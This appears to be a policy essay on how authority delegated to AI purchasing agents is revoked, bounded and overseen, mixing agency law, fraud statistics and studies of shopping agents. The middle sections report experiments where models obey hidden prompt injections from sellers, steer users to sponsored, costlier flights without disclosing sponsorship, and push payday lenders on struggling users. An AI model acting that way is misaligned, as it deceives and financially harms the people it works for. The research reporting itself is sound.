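An AI agent's authority is durable in practice, even if its user never considered whether it should be, because its credentials keep working after she becomes incapacitated or dies. If a bakery's owner has a stroke on Sunday, her agent may order 700 dollars of flour on Monday even though the shop will be closed.

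*Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* describes the problem of "ghost execution", in which valid credentials continue to authorise actions after the purpose behind them has ended. The paper, by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, is a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity. It points out that renewing a credential at 3 a.m. shows only that the software is still running, not that anyone still wants the job done.

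They propose that systems check, whenever an agent acts, whether its user can still authorise, redirect or stop it. They distinguish five conditions:

| User's condition | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Normal | Follow her current instructions |
| Temporarily unavailable | Continue under her earlier instructions |
| Impaired | Do only what she authorised in advance for this condition; new instructions wait |
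| Unresponsive | Act under a person she has designated |
| Permanently incapacitated | Act under the designated person's formal legal authority, guided by her recorded wishes |

This gives the owner more choice than a power of attorney that is either durable or not. She could let the agent pay the rent while she is in hospital but stop it from ordering flour. The list has no entry for death, so a designer would need to add one that stops new purchases and gives the agent's records to whoever administers the estate.

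Identifying the user's condition is harder. Bucci and colleagues suggest using signs such as her presence, how quickly she responds and changes in her usual behaviour, but these may look much the same whether she is camping or in a coma. Under the Restatement, the agent's authority ends only on notice that the loss of capacity is permanent or that a court has ruled on it, which often comes late. Software that treats silence as illness would act sooner but would often be wrong. The draft leaves open who should have the authority to decide.

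Delaying an impaired user's new instructions creates another difficulty, because she may be telling the agent to stop. The agent could immediately accept any instruction that only reduces its authority. That would be safe for flour orders but perhaps not for insurance premiums or care-home fees, since a confused user might cancel something she depends on.

For a small business such as a bakery, a weekly confirmation from the owner may be more practical than a judgement about her health. If she hasn't confirmed by Sunday evening, the agent stops buying, continues to pay rent and insurance, and alerts her business partner. The bakery might miss a flour delivery because she went camping and didn't confirm. She may also start confirming without thinking, but the agent would still stop buying if she were unconscious and unable to confirm.

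### How quickly a revocation takes effect

When the owner does revoke an agent's authority, the revocation has to reach the computers that check the agent's credentials. Under *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, credentials based on a revoked key remain valid until the computer checking them detects the revocation. The bank was in much the same position before it received the father's letter.

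A valid signature doesn't show whether a credential has since been revoked. The mill could check with the issuer on every order, which gives a current answer but slows each purchase. It could instead download a revocation list of the credentials users have cancelled. If it does so every hour on the hour, it won't learn of a cancellation at 10:01 until 11:00.

Short-lived credentials avoid the need for a list of revoked ones. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a token that lasts five minutes. The agent has to keep requesting new tokens, and its authority ends when the issuer refuses. The paper warns that tokens merchants can check entirely offline are extremely hard or even impossible to revoke.

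All of these methods depend on a connection that may fail. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) proposes refusing actions with serious consequences when the system cannot get a fresh revocation status. Blackburn and colleagues likewise base the acceptable age of the information on the risk. During an outage, the bakery's agent might still buy 30 dollars of milk but not 700 dollars of flour.

### Twelve thousand dollars in 15 minutes

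Suppose a faulty agent makes 20 payments a minute of 40 dollars each, and the owner's revocation takes 15 minutes to take effect. The agent spends 20 × 40 × 15 = 12,000 dollars after she has told it to stop. A cap on total spending may stop it sooner:

| Delay after revocation | Spending without a cap | Spending with an unused 5,000-dollar cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $800 | $800 |
| 5 minutes | $4,000 | $4,000 |
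| 15 minutes | $12,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 hour | $48,000 | $5,000 |

The agent reaches the cap after 125 payments, which take six minutes and 15 seconds. If it had already spent 4,300 dollars that month, it could make only 17 more payments, totaling 680 dollars, and would have to stop after 51 seconds.

The cap also limits losses before the owner notices the fault. If the fault starts at 2 a.m. and she wakes at 7, an agent with no cap could spend 240,000 dollars in that time, provided the account held that much. Five-minute credentials would not help, because the issuer would keep renewing them. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends expiring authorisations because they limit the worst-case loss even when revocation is late. That is true only if the authority ends on the expiry date and the software does not renew it automatically.

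*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes an allowance for permissions beyond an agent's normal ones. The allowance refills at a steady rate, and a user can top it up. Over any period, the agent's use of extra permissions cannot exceed what was left at the start plus the refills and top-ups. The paper acknowledges that delayed revocation can push the agent over this bound, and that the bound limits exposure rather than harm. A spending cap doesn't limit harm either, since a 40-dollar fee to cancel the bakery's insurance could do more damage than 700 dollars of unwanted flour.

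*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes recording when the agent's authority was legally withdrawn and when the software actually stopped, so that the parties can measure the delay. The owner could then see which payments the agent made after she revoked its authority.

### Work already under way

Closing the program does not necessarily stop what it has started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has made a reservation with another company and left a message in a queue. In the bakery's case, the agent might have reserved flour at the mill. Even after the owner has cancelled the task, revoked the agent's token and seen that the program has closed, the mill's system can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into an order.

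In Zhu and Wang's remedy, the system first stops issuing authority under the owner's old permission. Each company that can complete an action then installs a "fence", a check that rejects anything that still depends on that permission. In their tests, a scheduled action went through in two runs where only the task was cancelled and in one where the authority was withdrawn but there was no fence. It was blocked in two runs that used both steps. These were small tests of their own design, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how often it occurs in real payment systems.

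One system reports "indeterminate" when it cannot confirm that everything has stopped, instead of treating a lack of response as success. This matters if the connection fails during a purchase. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that revocation can then block a second attempt but cannot show whether the first one succeeded. It proposes counting the item as possibly bought until the seller confirms what happened.

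Authority that the agent has passed on is even harder to withdraw. Suppose the bakery's agent uses a delivery agent, which uses a courier's agent at another company, and the owner wants to remove the delivery agent. If the system revokes everything below it, the courier's agent loses its authority even if the bakery also uses it directly. If the system revokes only agents run by the same company, the courier's agent may continue when it should stop. *VERA* (2026) avoids both errors by comparing which agents the owner's authority reaches before and after she removes the link, then revoking those it no longer reaches. The system needs a complete record of who passed authority to whom to do this.

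Agents can also lose authority automatically when the agent above them stops. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a scheme in which the upper agent must regularly prove that it is still live, or the credentials below it lapse. This limits the "zombie window", the time in which a lower agent can continue after the upper one has lost its authority. But delays can add up along a chain. If each of three agents renews its credential from the one above every five minutes, the last could keep working for almost 15 minutes. At 20 payments a minute, each of 40 dollars, the loss could reach nearly 12,000 dollars.

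### Contracts that remain after the agent stops

Even an instant revocation affects only what the agent does next. Suppose the agent orders 780 dollars' worth of cake boxes at 10:00, the packaging firm accepts at 10:05, and the owner revokes the agent's authority at 10:30. The contract was formed while the agent still had authority, so the owner owes the 780 dollars even if she blocks the payment. If she dies that afternoon, the firm can generally claim the money from her estate.

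The result might be different if the firm had not replied by 10:30. An order is usually only an offer until the seller accepts it, and the owner can normally withdraw it by telling the seller before then. A message to the wallet or the agent doesn't withdraw it. When she finds a fault, she should block payments first, since the agent in the earlier example spends 800 dollars a minute, and then telephone each supplier. The call cancels any order the supplier has not yet accepted and removes the supplier's reason to trust the agent's next one. She should also ask each supplier what the agent has ordered, because the agent's own records may be incomplete. The packaging firm may agree to take back plain boxes, but probably not boxes printed with the bakery's name.

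## Loyalty and care within the limits

The agent that ordered 780 dollars' worth of cake boxes had authority to do so, because the packaging firm was on the owner's list and the price was under 800 dollars. But a delegate can respect every limit and still buy too much, overpay, or choose goods for reasons unrelated to the bakery's needs.

### Exceeding authority and misusing it

Suppose the bakery has a human buyer with the same limits as the agent. If he tries to buy 1,200 dollars' worth of boxes, he exceeds his authority, and his card's 800-dollar limit blocks the payment. Now suppose the packaging firm's salesman has given him football tickets. He orders 1,000 premium boxes at 78 cents each, although the firm's plain boxes would do just as well at 60 cents. The 780-dollar payment is within the limit, so it goes through, and the bakery wastes 180 dollars.

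A limit of 600 dollars would have stopped this order, but it would also block the usual 700 dollars of flour. The 5,000-dollar monthly limit at least caps what the buyer can waste, however badly he chooses.

Within the limits, the law gives the delegate duties of loyalty and care. The buyer who spent the bakery's money to return the salesman's favour broke his duty of loyalty. If he had merely forgotten to look at the price list, he would have broken his duty of care. The bakery loses 180 dollars either way, but a checklist might prevent the careless mistake, while a disloyal buyer would still order the premium boxes after filling it in.

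### Duties the principal can waive

Section 114 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law by NCCUSL, sets out duties that bind a delegate once she accepts the role, which she can do simply by using her authority. The principal can change or remove some of these duties, but the rest apply whatever the power of attorney says.

| Duty | Can the principal waive it? | What it means for a daughter managing her father's money |
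|---|---|---|
| Follow his reasonable expectations if she actually knows them, and otherwise act in his best interest | No | She keeps paying for the expensive newspaper he has always read |
| Act in good faith, meaning honestly | No | She does not invent a care bill to get cash |
| Stay within the authority granted | No | She does not sell his house if he authorised only banking |
| Act loyally for his benefit | Yes | She spends his money on him, not on herself |
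| Avoid conflicts of interest that impair her impartiality | Yes | She does not hire her own firm to paint his house |
| Show the care, competence and diligence usual for delegates in similar circumstances | Yes | She checks a roofer's price before paying |
| Keep records of receipts, payments and transactions | Yes | She can show where the money went |

The agent must also cooperate with whoever makes the principal's health-care decisions and try to preserve the principal's plans for who inherits, unless the principal waives these duties too.

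A principal can waive the delegate's duty of loyalty but not the duty of good faith. NCCUSL gives the example of a principal who wants to invest in a business that belongs to the delegate. Under the ordinary duties, a daughter who put her father's money into her own café would risk a lawsuit, so he can state his wish in the document, relax the duties, or do both. She must still act honestly and do what she knows he expects, so if he meant the money for a new café oven, she cannot spend it on a holiday.

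The Act's duty of loyalty is milder than the traditional one, which required a delegate to act solely for the principal. A daughter who acts carefully and in her father's best interest is not liable merely because she benefits too. For example, she can repair the roof of a house she expects to inherit. NCCUSL relaxed the rule because most delegates are relatives, who often own property jointly with the principal or stand to inherit it. The duty of care can be stricter for an expert. If the father chose his daughter because she is an accountant, a court must consider her skills when it judges her work.

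The Act puts known expectations ahead of best interest so that people keep control over how others spend their money. A bakery's delegate who knows that the owner wants to support a local mill should therefore not switch to cheaper flour from elsewhere. Loyalty is hard to measure from prices alone because the loyal choice can cost more than the cheapest one.

### How far a clause can excuse the delegate

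The principal can also leave the duties in place and agree not to hold the delegate liable for breaking them. Section 115 makes such a clause binding, but the clause does not protect a delegate who acts dishonestly, with an improper motive, or with reckless indifference to the principal's best interest or the purposes of the document. The clause also fails if the delegate got it into the document by abusing the principal's trust.

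Suppose the father's document contains such a clause. If his daughter mistakenly pays a roofer's 900-dollar bill twice, he cannot claim the money from her. If she ignores three letters from the bank warning that the roofer is a fraudster and keeps paying him, a court could well call that reckless indifference. NCCUSL thinks these clauses should be rare, but considers them useful when quarrelling relatives are likely to challenge whatever the delegate does.

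An AI provider's terms of service may limit its liability much more broadly, and section 115 does not apply to them. A legislature could apply the same limit to those terms. A provider might then exclude liability for an honest error in counting boxes, but not for steering a purchase towards a seller who paid it commission.

### Why the duties work on people

A daughter who thinks of taking her father's money has reasons to hesitate. A court could end her authority and make her repay the money from her own savings. A prosecutor could charge her with theft, and her family and employer might hear about it. These threats deter her because she has money, freedom and a good name to lose.

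An AI agent has no savings to lose and cannot go to prison. Its provider can retrain or withdraw it after bad behaviour, but that fixes a product and deters nobody, except perhaps the provider. The reputation at stake is also the provider's, and it suffers only if customers notice a problem. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) conclude in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, that a duty of loyalty placed on the software itself would be unenforceable.

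A principal therefore has to rely on how the model behaves, which depends on its training and instructions. Experiments have tested how carefully shopping agents choose and how loyal they are to the user when someone else's interests conflict with the user's.

### How carefully shopping agents choose

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to find out what influences AI buyers. Each page showed eight products of one type, such as toothpaste or office lamps, in two rows of four. They asked the agent to choose a good one for a typical person. For each type of product, they generated 500 pages, shuffling the positions and randomly varying the prices, ratings and labels, so that they could attribute consistent differences in the choices to those changes.

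A product's position strongly affected how often the agents chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5 percent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the left column, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to choose products on the right. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

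An "Overall Pick" label from the shop had an even larger effect on Gemini. In the researchers' statistical model, the label multiplied the odds that Gemini would choose a product by about 6.67, which raises a 10 percent chance (odds of 1 to 9) to 42.6 percent (odds of 6.67 to 9). The seller could more than double the price and the product would still be as attractive to Gemini as it was without the label. The same label raised a 10 percent chance to 24.3 percent with Claude and 19.9 percent with GPT-4.1. A "Sponsored" label slightly lowered a 10 percent chance, to between 7.9 and 8.9 percent.

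Some of this may be sensible, since a shop's recommendation can contain information about quality. Missing a lower price on an otherwise identical product is harder to defend, and GPT-4.1 did so in about 9 percent of trials when the price difference was small. Sellers could also exploit the agents' preferences. When a second AI model rewrote one product's description without inventing features, that product's share of purchases rose significantly in a quarter of the combinations of product type and buying model, by as much as 23.6 percentage points.

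*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, used AI agents to represent both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 simulated customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating. The researchers valued a fully suitable purchase at twice the average price of the items and an unsuitable one at nothing. If an agent paid 10 dollars for a meal whose average price was 11 dollars, its customer gained 12 dollars if the restaurant had outdoor seating and lost 10 if it didn't.

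When given the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. All the models did worse when they had to search for themselves. Showing the agents 100 search results instead of three reduced the customers' total gain by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and the market, so a business could gain more from replying quickly than from charging less.

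The businesses then tried fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about rivals and hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to the agents' mistakes, because every buying agent had instructions to serve its customer.

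All these models now have successors, but research still finds ordering effects. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared five models with human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents searched more widely than people and were less influenced by rank, but they still inspected lower-ranked products less often and were least likely to inspect those in the middle of the list. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures sellers' influence in units of price, also found a strong bias towards whatever came first.

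Ordinary software can prevent some careless choices. If the bakery's owner approved three packaging firms, the payment system could withhold payment until the agent had collected a quote from each. An agent inclined to accept the first offer of 700 dollars would then at least see the 600-dollar offer. The system could also flag any order for which a cheaper quote existed and prompt the agent for a reason.

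### Whom the agent serves when interests conflict

A rule about quotes protects the owner less when the agent's provider wants her to spend more. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this conflict with 23 models acting as assistants on a flight-booking site. The site's instructions, which the user did not see, asked but did not order the model to favour certain airlines that paid commission. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so that a model's preference for a particular airline would not be mistaken for an effect of sponsorship.

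In the April version of the paper, 18 of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. On average, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83 percent of the time, GPT-5.1 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus 28 percent. Models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64.1 percent) than to poorer users (48.6 percent). When Claude 4.5 Opus suggested a sponsored flight to users who had asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98 percent of the time.

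*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open models, including two released in 2026, and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time on average, but only 1.0 percent when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. For the OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53 percent to zero. A bakery owner could put a similar request in her agent's standing instructions, though the study did not test unsupervised purchases.

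Comparing prices does not help a user who should not buy the product at all. In another test, the assistant was instructed to promote payday lenders, and the user described money troubles. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. These figures come from a keyword search that could have counted warnings as promotion, but a check of 30 replies suggested this had little effect.

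These experiments tested how models respond when a company asks them to favour its partners, not how often companies ask. Steering also does not always leave buyers worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, with 2,012 participants in all, on ways of promoting randomly chosen sponsored e-books. People chose these books far more often when an AI system tried to persuade them in conversation than when they saw the books through traditional placement in search results. But the share of people who would rather keep their book than take a dollar was not significantly lower in the group that the AI had tried to persuade.

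### Moving the duty to the provider

A real company could set up the same conflict without breaking into anything. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical developer that configures a shopping agent to favour shops that share their revenue with the developer. The user never sees this preference because it is in hidden instructions and in the agent's connections to other software.

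Suppose the provider of the bakery's agent earns a 5 percent commission on the packaging firm's sales through the agent, and has told the agent to suggest premium boxes. The owner's list stops the agent from switching to another firm, but the agent can still buy the 780-dollar boxes instead of the 600-dollar ones, which earns the provider 39 dollars. Every mandate and signature is valid, and the packaging firm has no reason to complain.

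Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals", because they influence the agent without owing the user the duties that agency law would impose on a human delegate. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, apply the term to platforms and advertisers as well. Lee would adapt the duty of loyalty to cover developers. Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to do this on their own, since agency requires the principal to control what the agent does, so they want Congress to impose the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. These companies would have to:

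- disclose referral fees, shared revenue and other commercial ties that could influence the agent
- not steer users to their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions

The paper's main example is Amazon, whose shopping agent can recommend Amazon's products and buy from competing websites. Amazon also sells advertising, and users cannot see how the agent weighs the alternatives. These facts are evidence of a conflict of interest, but they do not show that the agent actually steers users toward choices that benefit Amazon.

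Disclosure is the easiest of these duties to introduce. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already expects endorsers to reveal connections that might affect how much weight people give their recommendations, but it is unclear how regulators will apply this to AI agents. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found that the wording of software tools' descriptions affects which tools agents choose, but it leaves open whether the FTC's guidance covers text that only an agent reads. Disclosure also helps less when the user never sees the alternatives. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) points out that people can scroll past or block an ordinary advertisement, whereas a conversation mixes advertising with advice. A general notice that the provider "may receive commission" would tell the bakery's owner very little. A line on the order stating that the provider earned 39 dollars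 and that plain boxes cost 180 dollars less would be more useful to her.

A best-interest rule, like those for many financial advisers, would forbid the provider to choose the premium boxes for the sake of its commission, even if it disclosed the payment. Genasci Smith and colleagues model their proposal on the American pensions law of 1974, under which a company owes such duties only to the extent that it performs certain functions. A provider would owe loyalty when its agent acted for a user, but not in the rest of its business. The proposal would start with health care and finance, so it would not cover the bakery at first. A breach would also be hard to prove, because the provider could argue that premium boxes attract customers. Banning commissions that vary by seller would be easier to enforce, although providers would probably charge users more to make up for the lost income.

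Independent testing could reveal steering that no single customer would notice. A tester could give the agent the same order several hundred times, with a choice of two packaging firms, and vary which one, if either, pays the provider a commission. If the agent chooses a firm 50 percent of the time when neither pays and 80 percent when that firm does, the commission has probably influenced it. The tester would need the version that customers use, including its hidden instructions, and the provider must not be able to recognise the test.

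Small errors can ruin such a test. When Maier and colleagues first rebuilt the flight experiment, the AI model used to classify the answers ran out of space before classifying them. The apparent rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7 percent, although the original results implied about 65 percent. A regulator relying on the lower figure would have approved a heavily biased model.

Test results also go out of date. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top. The bakery's provider could pass a test in March and change the model, or its hidden instructions, in April.

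## How abuse is detected and how much is missed

A provider can change its model a month after the model passes a test, so somebody also has to check what the agent does with the owner's money. Human delegates need checking too, because a dishonest one usually has valid authority and makes payments that look ordinary, which most controls don't stop. People discover the abuse when they become suspicious and can see the records.

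### Relatives can go to court but cannot demand the accounts

Suppose a daughter manages the money of her father, who has dementia and no longer reads his bank statements, and she pays herself 400 dollars a month for "shopping". Her brother notices that their father's fridge is always empty and asks her for the accounts. She can refuse him under section 114(h) of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act. She must produce them only for a court, her father, a guardian or other fiduciary acting for him, a welfare agency or, after his death, whoever takes over his estate. She then has 30 days to comply or explain why she needs more time, in which case she gets at most another 30 days. NCCUSL kept the list short to protect privacy, since a father may not want all his children to read his bank statements.

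Under Section 116, the brother can also ask a court to review his sister's conduct. So can a spouse, an heir, a carer, a welfare agency, a bank that has been handed the document, or anyone else who shows enough interest in the father's welfare. NCCUSL thought court review might often be the only way to detect and stop the abuse of an incapacitated principal. The father can have the case dismissed unless the court finds that he lacks the capacity to revoke the sister's authority. But the brother may have to pay a lawyer before he has seen any statements.

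If the father had appointed both children, either could act alone, and the brother would have no duty to watch his sister. But once he actually knew she was stealing, he would have to tell their father or, if their father could no longer understand, take reasonable steps to protect him. If he didn't, he would be liable for the losses he could have prevented.

States could require regular accounts instead of waiting for a complaint, but Whitton found in 2007 that very few did. North Carolina, for example, required yearly accounts to the court once the principal lost capacity, but let the principal waive them. Closer supervision would bring back much of the cost and intrusion of guardianship, which people sign powers of attorney to avoid.

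### Complaints to the Public Guardian

In England and Wales, a relative or neighbour can complain to a public agency, the Office of the Public Guardian, without hiring a lawyer. Its *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) reports that people raised 13,183 concerns in the year to March 2026, 17 percent more than the year before. The agency accepted 3,645 for investigation and directed the remaining 9,538 to other services. Its role is to protect people who lack mental capacity, and its oversight ends when the principal dies.

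It closed 2,982 investigations during the year. Thirteen percent, or roughly 390, led to action in the Court of Protection, and 5 percent ended in a milder step, such as asking the delegate for new accounts in a few months. The remaining 82 percent needed no further action, but they include cases where the investigation itself resolved a problem, so not all of them were false alarms.

The agency's lawyers filed 431 court applications arising from investigations and supervision. Most of their cases sought to remove either delegates under powers of attorney or deputies, whom the court appoints for people without a power of attorney. The figure counts requests rather than removals, and some delegates step down before the agency applies.

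The register holds 10.6 million powers of attorney, so there are about 12 concerns for every 10,000. This is not a rate of abuse, because many people on the register still manage their own money, some have one document for finances and another for health, and the concerns include complaints about deputies. The count also leaves out thefts that nobody has noticed.

Investigations took an average of 198 working days, against a target of 70. When the agency then went to court without first seeking agreement, a final order took an average of 161 more working days. A case that took the average time at both stages would last more than 16 months. In that time, a delegate who was stealing £400 a month could take another £6,400, unless a court suspended his authority sooner.

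Two cases in the annual report show what prompts people to complain. In one, a local authority was worried about a principal's care and about large gifts made from their money. The delegates refused to produce accounts, so investigators went to the banks and found that the principal was in debt. The court revoked both powers of attorney. In the other, a care home had served an eviction notice over unpaid fees. Investigators found no theft. The delegates felt overwhelmed and could not decide whether to sell the principal's house.

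A care home can easily spot unpaid fees, but a delegate who pays the fees on time while slowly emptying the resident's savings account gives the home no reason to complain.

### What banks see

Bank staff may notice when an 84-year-old customer who always came to the counter starts making daily cash withdrawals by card. American banks must report suspicious activity to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. In an analysis published in April 2024, FinCEN counted 155,415 reports linked to the financial exploitation of older people in the year to June 2023, covering about $27 billion of suspicious activity. These reports are of suspicions, including failed attempts. About four-fifths concerned scams, mostly by strangers, and about a fifth concerned theft by relatives, carers and other trusted people. The reports are confidential, so the brother would not learn that the bank had filed one.

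FINRA, which supervises American brokerage firms, requires them to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact, whom they may call if they suspect exploitation. The contact gets no power over the account. The father should name his son, because if his daughter were exploiting him, a call to her would only warn her.

A brokerage firm may also delay a payment if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting a customer aged 65 or over, or a younger adult who cannot protect themselves. Under FINRA's rule as amended in 2022, the delay can last 15 business days, plus 10 more if the firm's own review supports the suspicion and another 30 if the firm has told a state authority or a court. Many states have similar laws for banks. Holds are useful because the firm can act on reasonable suspicion without waiting for proof, which may take months to gather.

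### How many cases never reach an agency

The best-known attempt to measure how much abuse goes undetected is *Under the Radar*, a 2011 New York State study. Researchers interviewed more than 4,000 older residents by telephone and compared their answers with the records of agencies that help victims. About 42 in every 1,000 people described financial exploitation in the past year, while the agencies knew of about one in every 1,000, a ratio of about 44 to one.

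The study is old, covers one state, and includes stolen bank cards and forged signatures as well as powers of attorney. Its figure for unrecorded cases could also be too low, because people cannot tell an interviewer about a theft they have not noticed.

The evidence on powers of attorney alone is thinner. Whitton relied on surveys of lawyers, reporting that the United States had no national system for tracking abuse of these documents. In one survey, 53 percent of lawyers had come across fewer than five cases. In another, 62 percent thought that misuse occurred in 1 percent or less of the powers of attorney they had prepared or knew about. But lawyers know most about documents drafted by lawyers, and nobody had studied whether abuse was more common when people filled in a form at home.

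### How companies discover fraud

Companies keep better records than families do, and more people see those records. The largest regular study of fraud by employees, managers and owners is *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators. It covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories.

Tips exposed 43 percent of these frauds, internal audits 15 percent and management reviews 13 percent. Automated transaction monitoring exposed only about 3 percent. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, so their tips exposed about 24 percent of the frauds. Customers supplied 21 percent and suppliers 11 percent. A supplier who loses a contract to a rival's bribe, for example, has good reason to tell the buyer's boss.

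Colleagues may notice warning signs in how a fraudster lives or behaves. Investigators reported at least one sign in 84 percent of cases. In 39 percent the fraudster was living beyond his means, in 29 percent he had money troubles, and in 17 percent he was unusually close to a supplier or customer. But the study has no comparison group of honest employees, many of whom also have debts or new cars, so the signs may be more useful for explaining a fraud afterwards than for detecting one.

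The median fraud lasted 12 months and cost 104,000 dollars. Frauds involving false or inflated invoices lasted a median of 14 months, and those involving false expense claims lasted 18. The median loss was 40,000 dollars for frauds caught within six months and 1,115,000 dollars for those that lasted more than five years.

Some frauds survive only while the same person keeps the books. A bookkeeper who invents a supplier has to be there to answer questions about the invoice, and ACFE lists refusal to take holidays among the signs associated with long-running frauds. If the firm makes her take two weeks off, someone else has to do her work. Like the separation of duties, this requires a second person who can do the job. Only 24 percent of the American and Canadian organisations in the study required holidays or rotated jobs.

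ACFE's figures cover only the largest fraud that each investigator examined between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the investigator had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The median loss is therefore that of investigators' biggest cases, and petty thefts that ended in a quiet warning are mostly missing. Undetected frauds are missing too, such as that of a bookkeeper who has been stealing for nine years without anyone suspecting her. If many frauds like hers exist, the typical fraud lasts longer than 12 months.

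The figures on tips have the same problem, because they show how detected frauds came to light, not what share of all frauds a tip or a monitoring system would find. The often-quoted claim that organisations lose 5 percent of their revenue to fraud is the investigators' estimate, not a measurement. Police figures would be no better, since victims referred only 54 percent of these detected cases to the police.

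### When the bank must ask

A bank sees every payment from a company's account but does not normally have to ask what it is for. English law makes an exception when the person giving the instruction appears to be stealing from the customer. The rule is named after *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, decided in 1988. Quincecare had taken a loan to buy chemists' shops, and its chairman drew about £340,000 of it and misused most of the money. The judge held that a bank must not carry out an instruction while it has reasonable grounds to believe that the instruction is an attempt to misappropriate the customer's money. Barclays won because the chairman had seemed respectable and the bank had no such grounds. The judge did not want banks to treat every customer with suspicion.

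Claims under this rule rarely succeeded until *Singularis v Daiwa*, which reached the Supreme Court in 2019. Maan Al Sanea, the chairman and only shareholder of Singularis, had instructed the investment bank Daiwa to pay about 204 million dollars to other businesses in his group. The group was collapsing, and the explanations for the payments were weak. Daiwa's staff had recognised that the account needed close attention but did not monitor it closely. The court held Daiwa liable but reduced the damages by 25 percent for the company's own fault.

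In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a bank's duty to check suspicious instructions with the customer follows from the rules on authority. A delegate who is stealing has no actual authority for the payment, and a bank with good reason to suspect him cannot rely on his apparent authority, so it must check with the customer. Fraudsters had persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 from her own account to the United Arab Emirates, and she argued that Barclays should have questioned the payments. Because she had given the instructions herself, the bank had no doubt about her authority to resolve, and its duty was to pay.

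On this reasoning, the duty can protect the father from his daughter as well as a company from its chairman. It is less clear whether it protects a bakery from its AI agent. If the software is the owner's tool, its instruction counts as hers, and *Philipp* suggests that the bank may simply carry it out. An agent that misreads a stock note is also not dishonest in any ordinary sense. The bakery would have a better argument if a fraudster had taken over the agent and the bank could see signs of this, such as ten payments in one night to an account opened that week.

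Instead of waiting for a court to decide, the owner can use the bank mandate to require the bank to telephone her before it pays any new account or pays out more than a stated amount in a day. The bank would then have a clear instruction to follow, and nobody would have to argue about what it should have suspected.

### Finding a bad biller from many small complaints

With a direct debit, the payer is usually the only person who can tell that a payment is wrong. The bank can't distinguish a gym charging a former member from one charging a current member. Refund rights give the payer a reason to complain, but only if she reads her statement and recognises the name on it.

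One complaint could be a mistake by the gym or the member. Many complaints about the same gym are better evidence of abuse, and banks can count them. Nacha, which writes the rules for the American network that carries direct debits, sets a limit of 0.5 percent on debits that payers' banks send back as unauthorised. The rate is calculated over about two months, so a biller that collects 20,000 payments in that time would reach the limit with 100 such returns. Nacha can then question the bank that gave the biller access to the network, and can require it to bring the rate down. Nacha also sets separate levels of 3 percent for returns caused by problems such as closed accounts or wrong account numbers, and 15 percent for all returns. A high rate of wrong account numbers may mean that the biller bought or guessed the numbers.

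The unauthorised return rate counts complaints, which may be far fewer than the unauthorised debits. Suppose a company takes 9 dollars from each of 20,000 people who never agreed to pay. If only 80 of them notice and complain, the rate is 0.4 percent. The company returns 720 dollars, keeps 179,280 dollars and stays under the limit. It would probably be caught sooner if it took 900 dollars from each person. The company can also lower its rate by mixing in thousands of genuine payments.

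Under Nacha's rules, a bank can generally return an unauthorised debit from a consumer's account for 60 days, but it normally has only two banking days to return one from a business account like the bakery's. An owner who checks her statement at the end of the month will usually be too late to use this procedure.

Card networks could calculate similar rates for AI agents. If customers disputed 1,400 of the 200,000 purchases made through one provider's agent, the rate would be 0.7 percent. The network could see this pattern, which no single bakery could, and ask the provider to explain it. The rate would still miss an owner who receives rye flour instead of white and uses it without disputing the purchase. It would also be unreliable if the agents filed the disputes, since a faulty agent might dispute good purchases or ignore bad ones.

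### What records of an AI agent can replace

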